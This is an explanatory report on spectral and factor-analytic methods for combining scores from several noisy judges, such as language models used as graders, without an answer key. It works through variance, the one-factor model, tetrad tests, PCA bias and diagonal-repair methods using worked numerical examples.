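# Spectral aggregation of noisy judges: recovering a shared quality factor from the covariance of their scores

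## The problem: many imperfect judges and no answer key

Spectral aggregation is a family of statistical methods for combining the scores of several imperfect judges when there are no correct scores to check them against. A judge can be anything that scores items, such as a person, a classifier, or a language model prompted to give marks. The methods use the pattern of agreement among all the judges to estimate how far to trust each one. They find that pattern in the eigenvectors of a matrix, and the name comes from the matrix's set of eigenvalues, which is called its spectrum.

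Suppose ten language models each mark the same thousand answers from 1 to 10. One model rarely gives a mark below 7, another uses the whole scale, and on some answers the marks range from 3 to 9. Nobody has marked the answers by hand, so nobody knows which models mark well. The task is to combine the ten thousand marks into one score per answer.

This happens in practice, mostly because human marking costs too much. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for every diagnosis. That required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for expert panels, so three language models scored the diagnoses instead and their scores were averaged.

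### The score matrix and the two default rules

The input is a score matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per judge. The small invented example below has three judges and five items. The last two columns are not part of the matrix. The human scores are included only for checking the result, and someone aggregating the judges' scores would not have them.

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Plain average | Human score |
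|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.67 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.33 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.00 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.33 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.67 | 5 |

The plain average adds up each row and divides by the number of judges. The majority vote counts pass/fail verdicts. If each judge passes every item it scores at 7 or above, items C, D and E get at least two passes out of three, and A and B fail. (On numerical scores, a majority vote picks the most common score.) Both rules are easy to explain and have no parameters that could be estimated badly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as still the typical defaults for combining language-model judges.

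How good is an aggregate? Three measures recur in this literature, and all of them need human scores, at least for a test set.

Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average distance between the aggregated score and the human score. If item *i* has aggregated score *sᵢ* and human score *hᵢ*, then over *n* items

MAE = (|*s₁* − *h₁*| + … + |*sₙ* − *hₙ*|) / *n*.

Spearman's rank correlation depends only on order. It is 1 when the aggregate and the humans put the items in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Hauke and Kossowski (2011), in *Comparison of values of Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficient*, describe it as a measure of monotone association, so any relation that always rises counts as perfect, even if it isn't a straight line. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Judge 1 in the table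 swaps D and E relative to the humans, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9. The rank correlation is also 0.9 for judge 2, but only 0.5 for judge 3.

For yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two answers, accuracy is the share of items on which the aggregate agrees with the human reviewers. If the reviewers accept C, D and E, the majority vote matches them on all five items, while judge 3 alone matches them on two.

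These measures can disagree badly, because shifting every score by the same amount changes the MAE but not the rank correlation. The plain average in the table puts the items in the human order, A, B, C, E, D, so its rank correlation is 1. But its MAE is 3.0, which is very poor on a ten-point scale, because the judges are too generous. Subtracting 3 from every average lowers the MAE to 0.27 without changing the order. An aggregate that ignores the judges and gives every item a 4 has an MAE of 1.2, far better than the uncorrected average, though it contains no information about which item is better.

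The medical jury had a mild form of this problem, in the opposite direction. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* compared the jury with 300 expert-panel scores and found generally good agreement, but the jury was consistently stricter than the panels and was later calibrated on those scores. Agreement among judges cannot reveal an offset that they all share, so finding one requires some human scores.

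MAE also depends on the units of the rating scale, so its values can be compared only within a dataset. Neither default was clearly better on the six scoring datasets that Zhao and colleagues tried, with 11 to 20 language models as judges. The average had the lower MAE on three datasets and the majority vote on the other three.

### Variance, covariance and correlation

To do better than equal votes, we have to learn something about the judges from the score matrix alone, starting with how each column varies and how the columns vary together.

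The variance of a judge's scores is their mean squared distance from the judge's mean. Judge 1's scores have mean 7 and differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. (Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of items, which makes no difference below.) Judge 2's scores are more spread out, with variance 8, and Judge 3's have variance 2.

The covariance of two judges is the mean product of their distances. It is positive when they tend to be above their own means on the same items. For judges 1 and 2 the products are 8, 2, 0, 4 and 0, and the covariance is 14/5 = 2.8. The covariance matrix collects all of these, with the variances on the diagonal:

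| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Judge 2 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Judge 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Judge 3 seems to agree twice as much with judge 2 as with judge 1, but this is only because judge 2 uses bigger numbers. Correlation removes the effect: divide the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances. The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals the covariance of standardised scores, meaning scores shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Judges 1 and 2 correlate at 2.8/√(2 × 8) = 0.7, and judge 3 correlates with each of them at 0.3. (Spearman's rank correlation, as Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, explains, is this same coefficient applied to ranks.)

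### What equal votes assume

With these notions, we can state exactly the two assumptions that the defaults make. The assumptions play different roles.

Equal weights are justified when judges are equally reliable. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two are right 60% of the time, and all err independently, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the first judge alone. Averaging scores with equal weights usually does less damage. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, considers five judges with independent errors whose scores correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best possible weighting of the five correlates with quality at 0.89, and the plain average at 0.86. Adding judges who score at random always makes the plain average worse but doesn't affect the best weighting, which gives them no weight.

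The margin looks much the same on real data. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from ten candidate language models and had them rate 1,600 news summaries. The plain average reached a rank correlation of 0.543 with the human ratings, and the best of the eight methods compared reached 0.568. This difference of 0.025 suggests that clever weighting improves a panel only slightly.

When judges err independently, their mistakes tend to cancel as the panel grows. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites Condorcet (1785) as a classical source for this kind of argument. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven judges this rises to 92%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70% however many there are.

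For averages there is a formula. Let *v* be the mean variance of the judges' errors and *c* the mean covariance between the errors of two judges. The error of an average over *k* judges then has variance

*c* + (*v* − *c*)/*k*.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If *v* = 1 and the errors are independent, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.1. If *c* = 0.3 instead, ten judges reduce it to 0.37 and a million judges to about 0.3. Li and colleagues measured this effect in 32 language models on three tasks that required judging how two or more sentences relate logically. Based on which answers were right or wrong, the 32 models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

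Independence in this sense applies to the judges' errors, not their scores. Good judges' scores should correlate because they respond to the same items. But once an item's true quality is fixed, the remaining variation in scores should be independent across judges, a condition called conditional independence. Without an answer key, we see only the scores, and their covariance mixes the effects of shared quality and correlated errors.

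### Eigenvectors and rank one

A panel of ten judges has 45 pairwise correlations. Eigenvectors reduce them to a few directions. A direction here is a list of weights, one per judge, and an eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches: multiplying the matrix by the vector gives back the same vector times a number, the eigenvalue. In the example the correlation matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 elsewhere. Multiply it by the weights (3, 3, 2):

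- first row: 1 × 3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.7
- second row: 0.7 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.7
- third row: 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 3.8

The result is (5.7, 5.7, 3.8), which is 1.9 times (3, 3, 2). So (3, 3, 2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, −3), with eigenvalue 0.8, and (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.3.

If we standardise the three judges' scores and combine them using the weights of an eigenvector, scaled so that the squared weights sum to 1, the variance of the combined score is the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, gives the largest variance of any weights scaled this way. Here that variance is 1.9, and equal weights come close with 1.87. The three eigenvalues add up to 3, the total variance of the three standardised scores, so the leading eigenvector accounts for 63% of the total. Along this direction,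 all three judges' scores rise and fall together. The second eigenvector captures where judge 3 differs from the other two, and the third captures differences between judges 1 and 2.

The leading eigenvector gives judge 3 the smallest weight, and judge 3 also agrees least with the human scores, which the calculation did not use. Because the table is invented, this match does not prove that the method works. Whether low weight should go with low human agreement in general depends on why the judges' scores vary together. A shared preference for long answers would produce a leading direction just as easily as a shared ability to recognize quality.

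The rest of this report uses a special kind of rank-one matrix, in which every entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. For example, the list (3, 2, 1) generates the matrix with rows (9, 6, 3), (6, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 1). Every row is a multiple of every other. The list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and all other eigenvalues are zero because there is only one direction of variation.

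Something close to this turns up in real data, and the observation is more than a century old. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the standing of pupils at one school in four subjects, in telling musical pitches apart and in musical talent:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
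| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations almost always decrease to the right and down the table. Six numbers roughly reproduce it: 0.95 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.74 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.65 for music. The product for each pair is within 0.07 of their correlation. For example, the product for classics and mathematics is 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.70, which matches their correlation. The pattern holds only off the diagonal. Classics has a correlation of 1 with itself, but the product is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. This mismatch will need care later.

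### Origins

Spearman explained the table by a single hidden ability and treated each school subject as an independent estimate of it. This began factor analysis, the search for unobserved variables behind a set of correlations. The present problem is the same, with judges in place of subjects and items in place of pupils. Other fields reached it independently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. In anthropology, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to identify the informants who knew their own culture best. They tested their method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and applying factor analysis to how often each pair gave the same answer, corrected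 for guessing. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. The competence they inferred for each student without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with the competence computed from the key. Weighting the students by inferred competence recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The one error was on a false statement that most of the students believed, that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Batchelder and Romney (1988) named the problem in the title of a later paper, *Test theory without an answer key*. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) introduced the spectral version for classifiers in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. They showed that, for yes-or-no classifiers with independent errors, the off-diagonal covariances form a rank-one pattern whose eigenvector ranks the classifiers.

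Researchers began using language models as judges much later. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Their panel gave every model an equal vote. Later that year, in *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues objected that models differ in skill from task to task, and applied Dawid and Skene's method to panels of up to ten language models. By 2026 eigenvectors were also in use again. Zhao and colleagues use them to look for true quality among the several things language-model judges may have in common.

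## The one-factor model: why agreement reveals reliability

In the simplest panel to analyse, the quality of the items is the only thing that affects all the judges' scores. Some judges respond to it strongly and others weakly, and the rest of each judge's score is noise, independent of the other judges' noise. Two judges then agree only because both respond to quality, so how much they agree depends on how strongly each one responds.

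The one-factor model turns this into an equation. Standardise each judge's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and write judge *i*'s score on an item as

*xᵢ* = *λᵢQ* + *eᵢ*.

The quality factor *Q* is an unobserved variable with one value per item, and it too has mean 0 and variance 1. The number *λᵢ* is the judge's loading. The error *eᵢ* has mean 0 and does not correlate with *Q* or with any other judge's error.

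The judge's variance of 1 splits into *λᵢ*² from quality and a unique variance of 1 − *λᵢ*² from error. The unique variance is 0.19 for a judge with loading 0.9 and 0.91 for a judge with loading 0.3. The loading is also the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, because the error is uncorrelated with quality. Ahn takes this model from classical test theory and calls the loading the judge's reliability.

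Nobody observes *Q*, so nobody can compute that correlation directly. But the correlation between two judges is observable. It is the average, over items, of the product of their standardised scores:

*xᵢxⱼ* = *λᵢλⱼQ*² + *λᵢQeⱼ* + *λⱼQeᵢ* + *eᵢeⱼ*.

*Q*² averages 1, and the other three terms average 0 by assumption. What remains is

*rᵢⱼ* = *λᵢλⱼ*.

This is the rank-one pattern in Spearman's school table, and the loadings are the list of numbers behind it. The diagonal doesn't fit the pattern because a judge shares all of its error with itself, so its correlation with itself is 1 rather than *λᵢ*².

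Now take a panel of four judges with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The model implies these six correlations:

| | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Judge 2 | | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Judge 3 | | | 0.18 |

This table alone is enough to compare judges 1 and 2. Their correlations with judge 3 are 0.54 and 0.48, a ratio of 1.125. Their correlations with judge 4, 0.27 and 0.24, have the same ratio. This is also the ratio of their loadings, 0.9/0.8, because the loading of the judge they are both correlated with cancels out. Even judge 4, whose scores are 91% noise, gives the right comparison if there are enough items to measure the correlations well.

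### Two judges, three judges, four judges

Ratios rank the judges but don't say how good any of them is. For that, multiply judge 1's correlations with two others, which gives *λ*₁²*λ*₂*λ*₃, and divide by the correlation between those two, which is *λ*₂*λ*₃:

*λ*₁² = *r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃.

In the four-judge panel this is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so judge 1's loading is 0.9.

Several fields use this formula. Nutrition researchers call it the method of triads and typically apply it to a food questionnaire, a 24-hour recall and a biological marker, because they can't observe what people really eat. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* found ten studies that used it, and *Validity of the Diet Quality Questionnaire Compared with Observed Intake* applied it to the diets of Rwandan adults. In machine learning it is called the triplet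 method. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses it to estimate the accuracy of the rough automatic sources that label training data when there are no hand-made labels.

Two judges are too few to determine the loadings because they supply only one correlation for two unknowns. A correlation of 0.48 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, but also 0.6 and 0.8, 0.96 and 0.5, or about 0.69 for both. It shows only that each loading is at least 0.48 in size, since the other can't exceed 1.

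With a third judge, there are three correlations and three unknowns. This is just enough, provided all three loadings are nonzero, a condition Ahn also states. If judge 3 scores at random, its correlations with the other two judges are both zero, and the formula for judge 1 becomes 0/0.

A nearly random judge also makes the estimates unreliable, because the formula then divides by a small number. With 1,000 items, a correlation near 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the correlation between judges 3 and 4 is estimated as 0.15 instead of 0.18, and the others are exact, judge 1's loading computed from those two judges rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If the loading is computed from judges 2 and 3 instead, the same error of 0.03 in their correlation raises it only to 0.93. *Fast and Three-rious* proves an upper bound on the average error of the estimated accuracies, and the bound grows with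 the inverse fifth power of the smallest accuracy. Halving that accuracy multiplies the bound by 32, although the actual error may grow less.

Three judges usually can't test the model, because nearly any three correlations have a solution. The exceptions are correlations whose solution is impossible. Correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 give judge 1 a squared loading of 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12, but no correlation with quality can exceed 1. Correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2 give a squared loading of −0.8, but a square can't be negative. In *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008) also use two positive correlations and one negative to show that some valid correlation matrices don't fit the one-factor model. The nutrition review lists implausible coefficients as a known problem with the method of triads.

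With four judges there are six correlations for four loadings, and the two left over make a real test possible. Pair the judges off in each of the three possible ways and multiply:

*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃.

Each product contains every loading once, so all three must be equal. In the panel, 0.72 × 0.18, 0.54 × 0.24 and 0.27 × 0.48 all equal 0.1296. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. Equal products also mean that we get the same loading for judge 1 whichever two other judges we use. For example, 0.54 × 0.27 / 0.18 again gives 0.81, the square of that loading.

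Larger panels offer many more checks. With ten judges, ten loadings must fit 45 correlations, which leaves 35 constraints. Drton and colleagues show that the tetrads account for every equation that the one-factor model imposes on the correlations.

A complete check of the one-factor model requires that all the tetrad differences vanish and that every squared loading lie between 0 and 1. Spearman believed the first condition was enough for scores to divide into one general part and independent specific parts. But suppose judge 1 correlates at 0.6 with each of three other judges, who correlate at 0.25 with one another. All three products of correlations are 0.15, so the tetrad differences vanish, but judge 1's loading would have to be 1.2.

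### Testing the tetrads on a finite set of items

On real data the products never match exactly. Spearman wrote that allowing for sampling error was "the greatest trouble in the whole development of the doctrine". Wishart published the variance of a tetrad difference in 1928, and Drton and colleagues use this variance in a test that divides the difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

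For the four-judge panel, Wishart's formula gives a standard error of 0.04 for the difference between the second and third products with 100 items, and 0.013 with 1,000. The products are only 0.13, so only large violations can be detected with 100 items. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and scores from 1 to 10 are not.

In Spearman's school table, the three products for classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. The loading of classics comes out at 0.98, 0.93 or 0.92, depending on which two other subjects we use. There were at most 33 pupils, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.47 has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The table is compatible with one factor, but the test is too weak to rule out many other explanations.

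Even a decisive pass on the tetrad test would not show that the factor is quality, because a preference for long answers that all the judges share in different degrees would produce equal products too. Spearman said that he had defined his general factor by site rather than by nature, and compared this to betting on a card lying face down. Others doubted that there was a single factor. According to *A gaggle of g's*, Thomson began in 1916 with dice experiments meant to show that many overlapping factors can produce the same orderly table.

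### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that a judge's score rises linearly with quality. Pass/fail judges with different standards violate this assumption. Suppose two lenient judges fail only the worst tenth of the items, two strict judges pass only the best tenth, and all four apply their standards without error. Judges with the same standard correlate perfectly, but a lenient judge and a strict judge correlate at only 0.11. (Each verdict has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the covariance is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01.) The tetrad products are 1, 0.012 and 0.012, so the panel appears to have two factors even though all four judges respond only to quality.

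Ahn deals with this by estimating the quality thresholds at which each judge moves from one mark to the next. On the 1,600 news summaries, the plain average of the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.543 with human ratings. Fitting the thresholds while treating all judges as equally reliable raised it to 0.551, so differences in how the judges used the scale seem to have lowered the correlation only slightly there.

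Conditional independence is harder to ensure. In 1904 Spearman worried that the three people who had graded village children's intelligence were "warped by the same prejudices". He corrected a correlation for grading errors in two ways, by formula and by pooling the three gradings. Shared prejudices would have made the results differ, but they came to 0.60 and 0.54, which Spearman judged close enough. In other cases, conditional independence clearly failed. Scores for crossing out every *a* on a printed page and for crossing out every *e* had far more in common than a general factor could explain. Marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation also correlated too highly, partly because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer.

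What then goes wrong is easy to see in the four-judge panel. Suppose judges 3 and 4 are two versions of one language model, and the mistakes they share raise their correlation from 0.18 to 0.48. If we apply the three-judge formula to judges 1, 3 and 4, the results are badly off:

| | True loading | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Judge 3 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Judge 4 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

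The formula attributes all agreement to quality, so it overrates the two judges that make the same mistakes and underrates the best judge. Nutrition researchers face the same problem with food questionnaires and 24-hour recalls, which are both self-reported. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* warns that the correlated errors can make a questionnaire look more valid than it is, and adds blood levels of nutrients, whose errors are probably unrelated to those in the self-reports. Parisi and colleagues suggest that judges' errors may be nearly independent when the judges are advisers who have not communicated, or algorithms with different designs or sources of information.

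Three judges alone would not be enough to detect the problem. Adding judge 2 reveals it, because the tetrad products are then unequal, at 0.35, 0.13 and 0.13. But the large product contains both *r*₁₂ and *r*₃₄, and either could be the inflated one. The six correlations fit two models equally well: the true one, in which judges 3 and 4 share errors, and one in which judges 1 and 2 share errors and the four loadings are 0.55, 0.49, 0.98 and 0.49. *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators* lists such tetrad-equivalent models among the limitations of its procedure. A fifth judge with independent errors would distinguish the two models, since the tetrads that combine it with judges 1, 2 and 3 would hold in the first and fail in the second.

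A panel can also lack a single common factor because its judges score different qualities. Suppose judges 1 and 2 score accuracy and judges 3 and 4 score style, each with a loading of 0.8 on its own target, and accuracy and style correlate at 0.5. Judges with the same target then correlate at 0.64, and judges with different targets at 0.32. Judge 1's loading is 0.8 if we compute it from judges 2 and 3, but 0.4 if we compute it from judges 3 and 4. If we had only the first three judges, we would not see this contradiction. The formula would give the two accuracy judges loadings of 0.8 and the style judge 0.4, even though the style judge measures style as well as the others measure accuracy. Models with several factors can represent such a panel, but they have more unknowns to estimate.

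The correlations must also all come from the same population of items, because a loading depends on the items as well as the judge. If a judge with loading 0.8 scores a new set of items whose quality has half the standard deviation, its loading falls to 0.55, because quality varies less while the judge's errors stay the same size. If some pairs of judges have scored a varied set and other pairs a uniform one, *λ*₁ has different values in different correlations and no longer cancels.

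Pooling unlike items causes a different failure, even when every judge scores all of them. Mix equal numbers of poems and legal summaries, and suppose each judge gives the summaries two points more on average but otherwise scores at random, with a standard deviation of one point. Every pair of judges then correlates at 0.5. The tetrad conditions hold exactly, each loading is 0.71, and the factor is the type of text. Mixing groups can greatly change a correlation. In 1904, Spearman found a correlation of −0.39 between intelligence and fine sensory discrimination in one group of mixed ages. After a correction for age, it was +0.41.

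### The sign and the unit of the factor

The last assumption is that most judges' scores correlate positively with quality. This assumption is necessary because the correlation between two judges depends only on the product of their loadings. Reversing the sign of all four loadings in the panel therefore leaves the six correlations unchanged. The reversed factor is low for good items and high for bad ones, and we can't distinguish it from the original using the judges' agreement alone, however much data we have.

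Covariance reveals which judges score in the same direction. If judge 4 alone used a scale on which 1 was the best mark, it would stand out because its correlations with the others would become −0.27, −0.24 and −0.18. But covariance doesn't reveal which direction is right. To decide that, Parisi and colleagues assume that most judges do better than chance. *Embroid* (2023), which uses the triplet method to improve a language model's predictions without labels, assumes this of every source. This stronger assumption fixes each source's sign separately. Ahn's program reverses the estimated qualities if they correlate negatively with the plain average.

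These rules give the loadings the wrong signs when the good judges are in the minority. Suppose judge 1 keeps its loading of 0.9 but the other three reward what they should penalise, so their loadings are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.3. The majority rule then gives the three bad judges positive loadings and the best judge −0.9. The loadings have the right magnitudes, but the ranking of the items is reversed.

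The unit of the factor is arbitrary in the same way. If we multiply *Q* by ten and divide every loading by ten, each score *xᵢ* stays the same. Setting the variance of *Q* to 1 is a convention that picks one of these equivalent versions. Standardising the scores also removes each judge's mean and spread, so the model can place an item one standard deviation above average quality but can't determine whether that deserves a 7 or a 9.

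Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, face this problem when combining numerical predictions, and they assume that the mean and variance of the true values are known. They point out that without this knowledge, one could shift and rescale the whole table of predictions without changing the correlations. The mean and variance can sometimes come from past experience or physical principles, but for marks on a rating scale they would normally have to come from an anchor set, a small set of items with trusted human scores. A few such scores can also show which sign the factor should have.

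## Estimating the loadings from the leading eigenvector

The three-judge formula uses only three correlations at a time, so a panel of ten judges yields 36 different estimates of each loading. The leading eigenvector uses all the correlations at once. It would give the loadings exactly if the whole matrix had the rank-one pattern.

To see why, write the product *λᵢλⱼ* in every cell, including the diagonal, and multiply this matrix by the list of loadings. Row *i* gives

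*λᵢ* × (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … + *λₖ*²).

Multiplying the matrix of products of loadings by the list of loadings scales every loading by the same number, the sum of the squared loadings. The list is therefore an eigenvector, and that sum is its eigenvalue. For the panel with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is 1.90. If the eigenvector is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, multiplying it by √1.90 restores the loadings.

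But the observed correlation matrix has 1s on its diagonal instead of squared loadings. The excess is each judge's unique variance, here 0.19, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.91. It is largest for the weakest judge and pulls the eigenvector towards that judge.

### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis, or PCA, takes the eigenvectors of the unmodified matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. A judge's private noise counts towards that variance as much as quality does. Factor analysis first removes the noise from the diagonal. In the Personality Project's online textbook, PCA approximates the correlation matrix *R* by *CC*′, a product of component loadings, while factor analysis approximates it by *FF*′ + *U*², where *U*² is a diagonal matrix of unique variances.

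For the four-judge panel, the leading eigenvector of the full correlation matrix is (1, 0.97, 0.85, 0.51), with eigenvalue 2.29. The true loadings are in the ratio (1, 0.89, 0.67, 0.33). PCA puts the judges in the right order, as it always does when standardised scores fit the one-factor model with positive loadings. But it gives judge 4 about half of judge 1's weight, while the true ratio is about a third.

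The size of the error follows from the eigenvector equation. Write *uᵢ* for the unique variance of judge *i*, *w* for the leading eigenvector and *μ* for its eigenvalue. Row *i* of the equation is

*λᵢ* × (*λ*₁*w*₁ + … + *λₖwₖ*) + *uᵢwᵢ* = *μwᵢ*.

The sum in brackets is the same for every judge, so *wᵢ* is proportional to *λᵢ*/(*μ* − *uᵢ*). The denominator is 2.29 − 0.19 = 2.10 for judge 1 and 2.29 − 0.91 = 1.38 for judge 4. Judge 4 is noisier, so its denominator is smaller, which inflates its weight relative to judge 1's by about half.

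The bias disappears when all the unique variances are equal, because the denominators in the formula are then equal too and PCA gives the right direction. Zhang, Cai and Wu (2018), in *Heteroskedastic PCA*, make the same point and add that PCA's direction can be far from the right one when the variances differ. For standardised scores, though, equal unique variances mean equal loadings, so there is nothing to gain from weighting the judges unequally.

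A large *μ* helps more often, because subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from it then makes little difference. Suppose the panel has 20 judges, five with each of the four loadings. The eigenvalue rises to 9.87, and the component loadings (the eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue) come close to the true ones:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loading | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
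| PCA, 4 judges | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| PCA, 20 judges | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Parisi and colleagues prove that the squared cosine of the angle between the PCA direction and the true one is at least 1 − 2/*s*, where *s* is the sum of squared loadings. With four judges, *s* is 1.9, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With 20 judges, the bound is 0.79, still far below the actual value, which is above 0.999.

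Extra judges help only if they respond to the same factor. According to *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis*, the gap between component loadings and factor loadings shrinks with the number of variables per factor, not with the total number of variables. Adding ten judges of style to a panel of four judges of accuracy would do little to improve the estimated loadings of the accuracy judges.

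In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) chose factor analysis over PCA for a table of 60 language models and 44 benchmarks, partly because a single column with high variance of its own can dominate a principal component. However, they standardised every column before the analysis, so no column could dominate just by having a larger spread. Standardising leaves only the milder bias shown in the table above.

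### Repairing the diagonal

The simplest fix is to replace the diagonal with zeros. This doesn't help with a correlation matrix, because subtracting 1 from every diagonal entry lowers every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. With a covariance matrix, it changes the eigenvectors but may not improve them. Zhang and colleagues prove that both ordinary PCA and PCA with a zero diagonal can be inconsistent, meaning that some error remains no matter how many items the judges score.

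A real repair has to work out what the diagonal would be without the noise. The off-diagonal entries contain enough information for this, and Parisi and colleagues extract it by taking logarithms, which turn the products into sums:

log |*rᵢⱼ*| = *tᵢ* + *tⱼ*, where *tᵢ* = log |*λᵢ*|.

Each pair of judges now gives one linear equation. In the four-judge panel, the logs of all six correlations add up to −6.130. Each judge appears in three pairs, so the four *t*s add up to a third of this, −2.043. The logs of judge 1's three correlations add up to −2.254, which equals 2*t*₁ plus the sum of all four *t*s. So *t*₁ = (−2.254 + 2.043)/2 = −0.105, and judge 1's loading is e^−0.105 = 0.90.

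On real data the equations are slightly inconsistent, so least squares is used to find the *t*s that fit best. The repaired diagonal entries are e^(2*tᵢ*), and the leading eigenvector of the repaired matrix gives the ranking. Taking logarithms discards the signs of the correlations, but the repaired matrix still has them, so its eigenvector also shows which judges score in opposite directions.

Correlations near zero cause trouble here because their logarithms are large negative numbers that are sensitive to error. Parisi and colleagues leave out any pair whose covariance is less than two standard errors from zero. They also describe a version that weights each pair by its squared covariance divided by the covariance's sampling variance. The corresponding weight for the panel's correlation of 0.72 is about 65 times the weight for its correlation of 0.18.

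Their third method avoids logarithms. It searches directly for a matrix *M* that minimises

Σ (*rᵢⱼ* − *Mᵢⱼ*)² + *θ* × trace(*M*),

where the sum runs over the off-diagonal cells only. Requiring *M* to have rank one would make the problem hard, with many false minima. Instead, the method requires only that *M* have no negative eigenvalues, and it penalises the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The penalty tends to push the small eigenvalues to zero. This makes the problem a semidefinite programme, a type that computers can solve reliably, but much more slowly than a set of linear equations. The user also has to choose the penalty weight *θ*.

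In Parisi and colleagues' simulations, the repairs all ranked the classifiers about equally well, and PCA on the unrepaired matrix was only slightly worse. With the linear equations and 600 items, the most accurate classifier had the largest entry in at least 80% of runs and one of the top five in more than 99%. The small difference between repaired and unrepaired rankings is expected, because they simulated 100 classifiers and the quantity corresponding to *s* averages about 9 in their design, close to its value for the 20-judge panel, where the bias has almost gone. Repairs matter much more for a panel of four or five language models.

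### Iterated principal-axis factoring

Psychologists usually correct the diagonal by iteration. Principal-axis factoring puts initial estimates of the communalities on the diagonal, finds the leading eigenvector, multiplies its squared entries by the eigenvalue to get better estimates, and repeats. A judge's communality is the part of the variance in that judge's scores that comes from the factor, which equals the squared loading when there is only one factor.

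Zhang and colleagues use the same loop, which they call HeteroPCA, and start from a diagonal of zeros. In the four-judge panel it produces these loadings:

| Round | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
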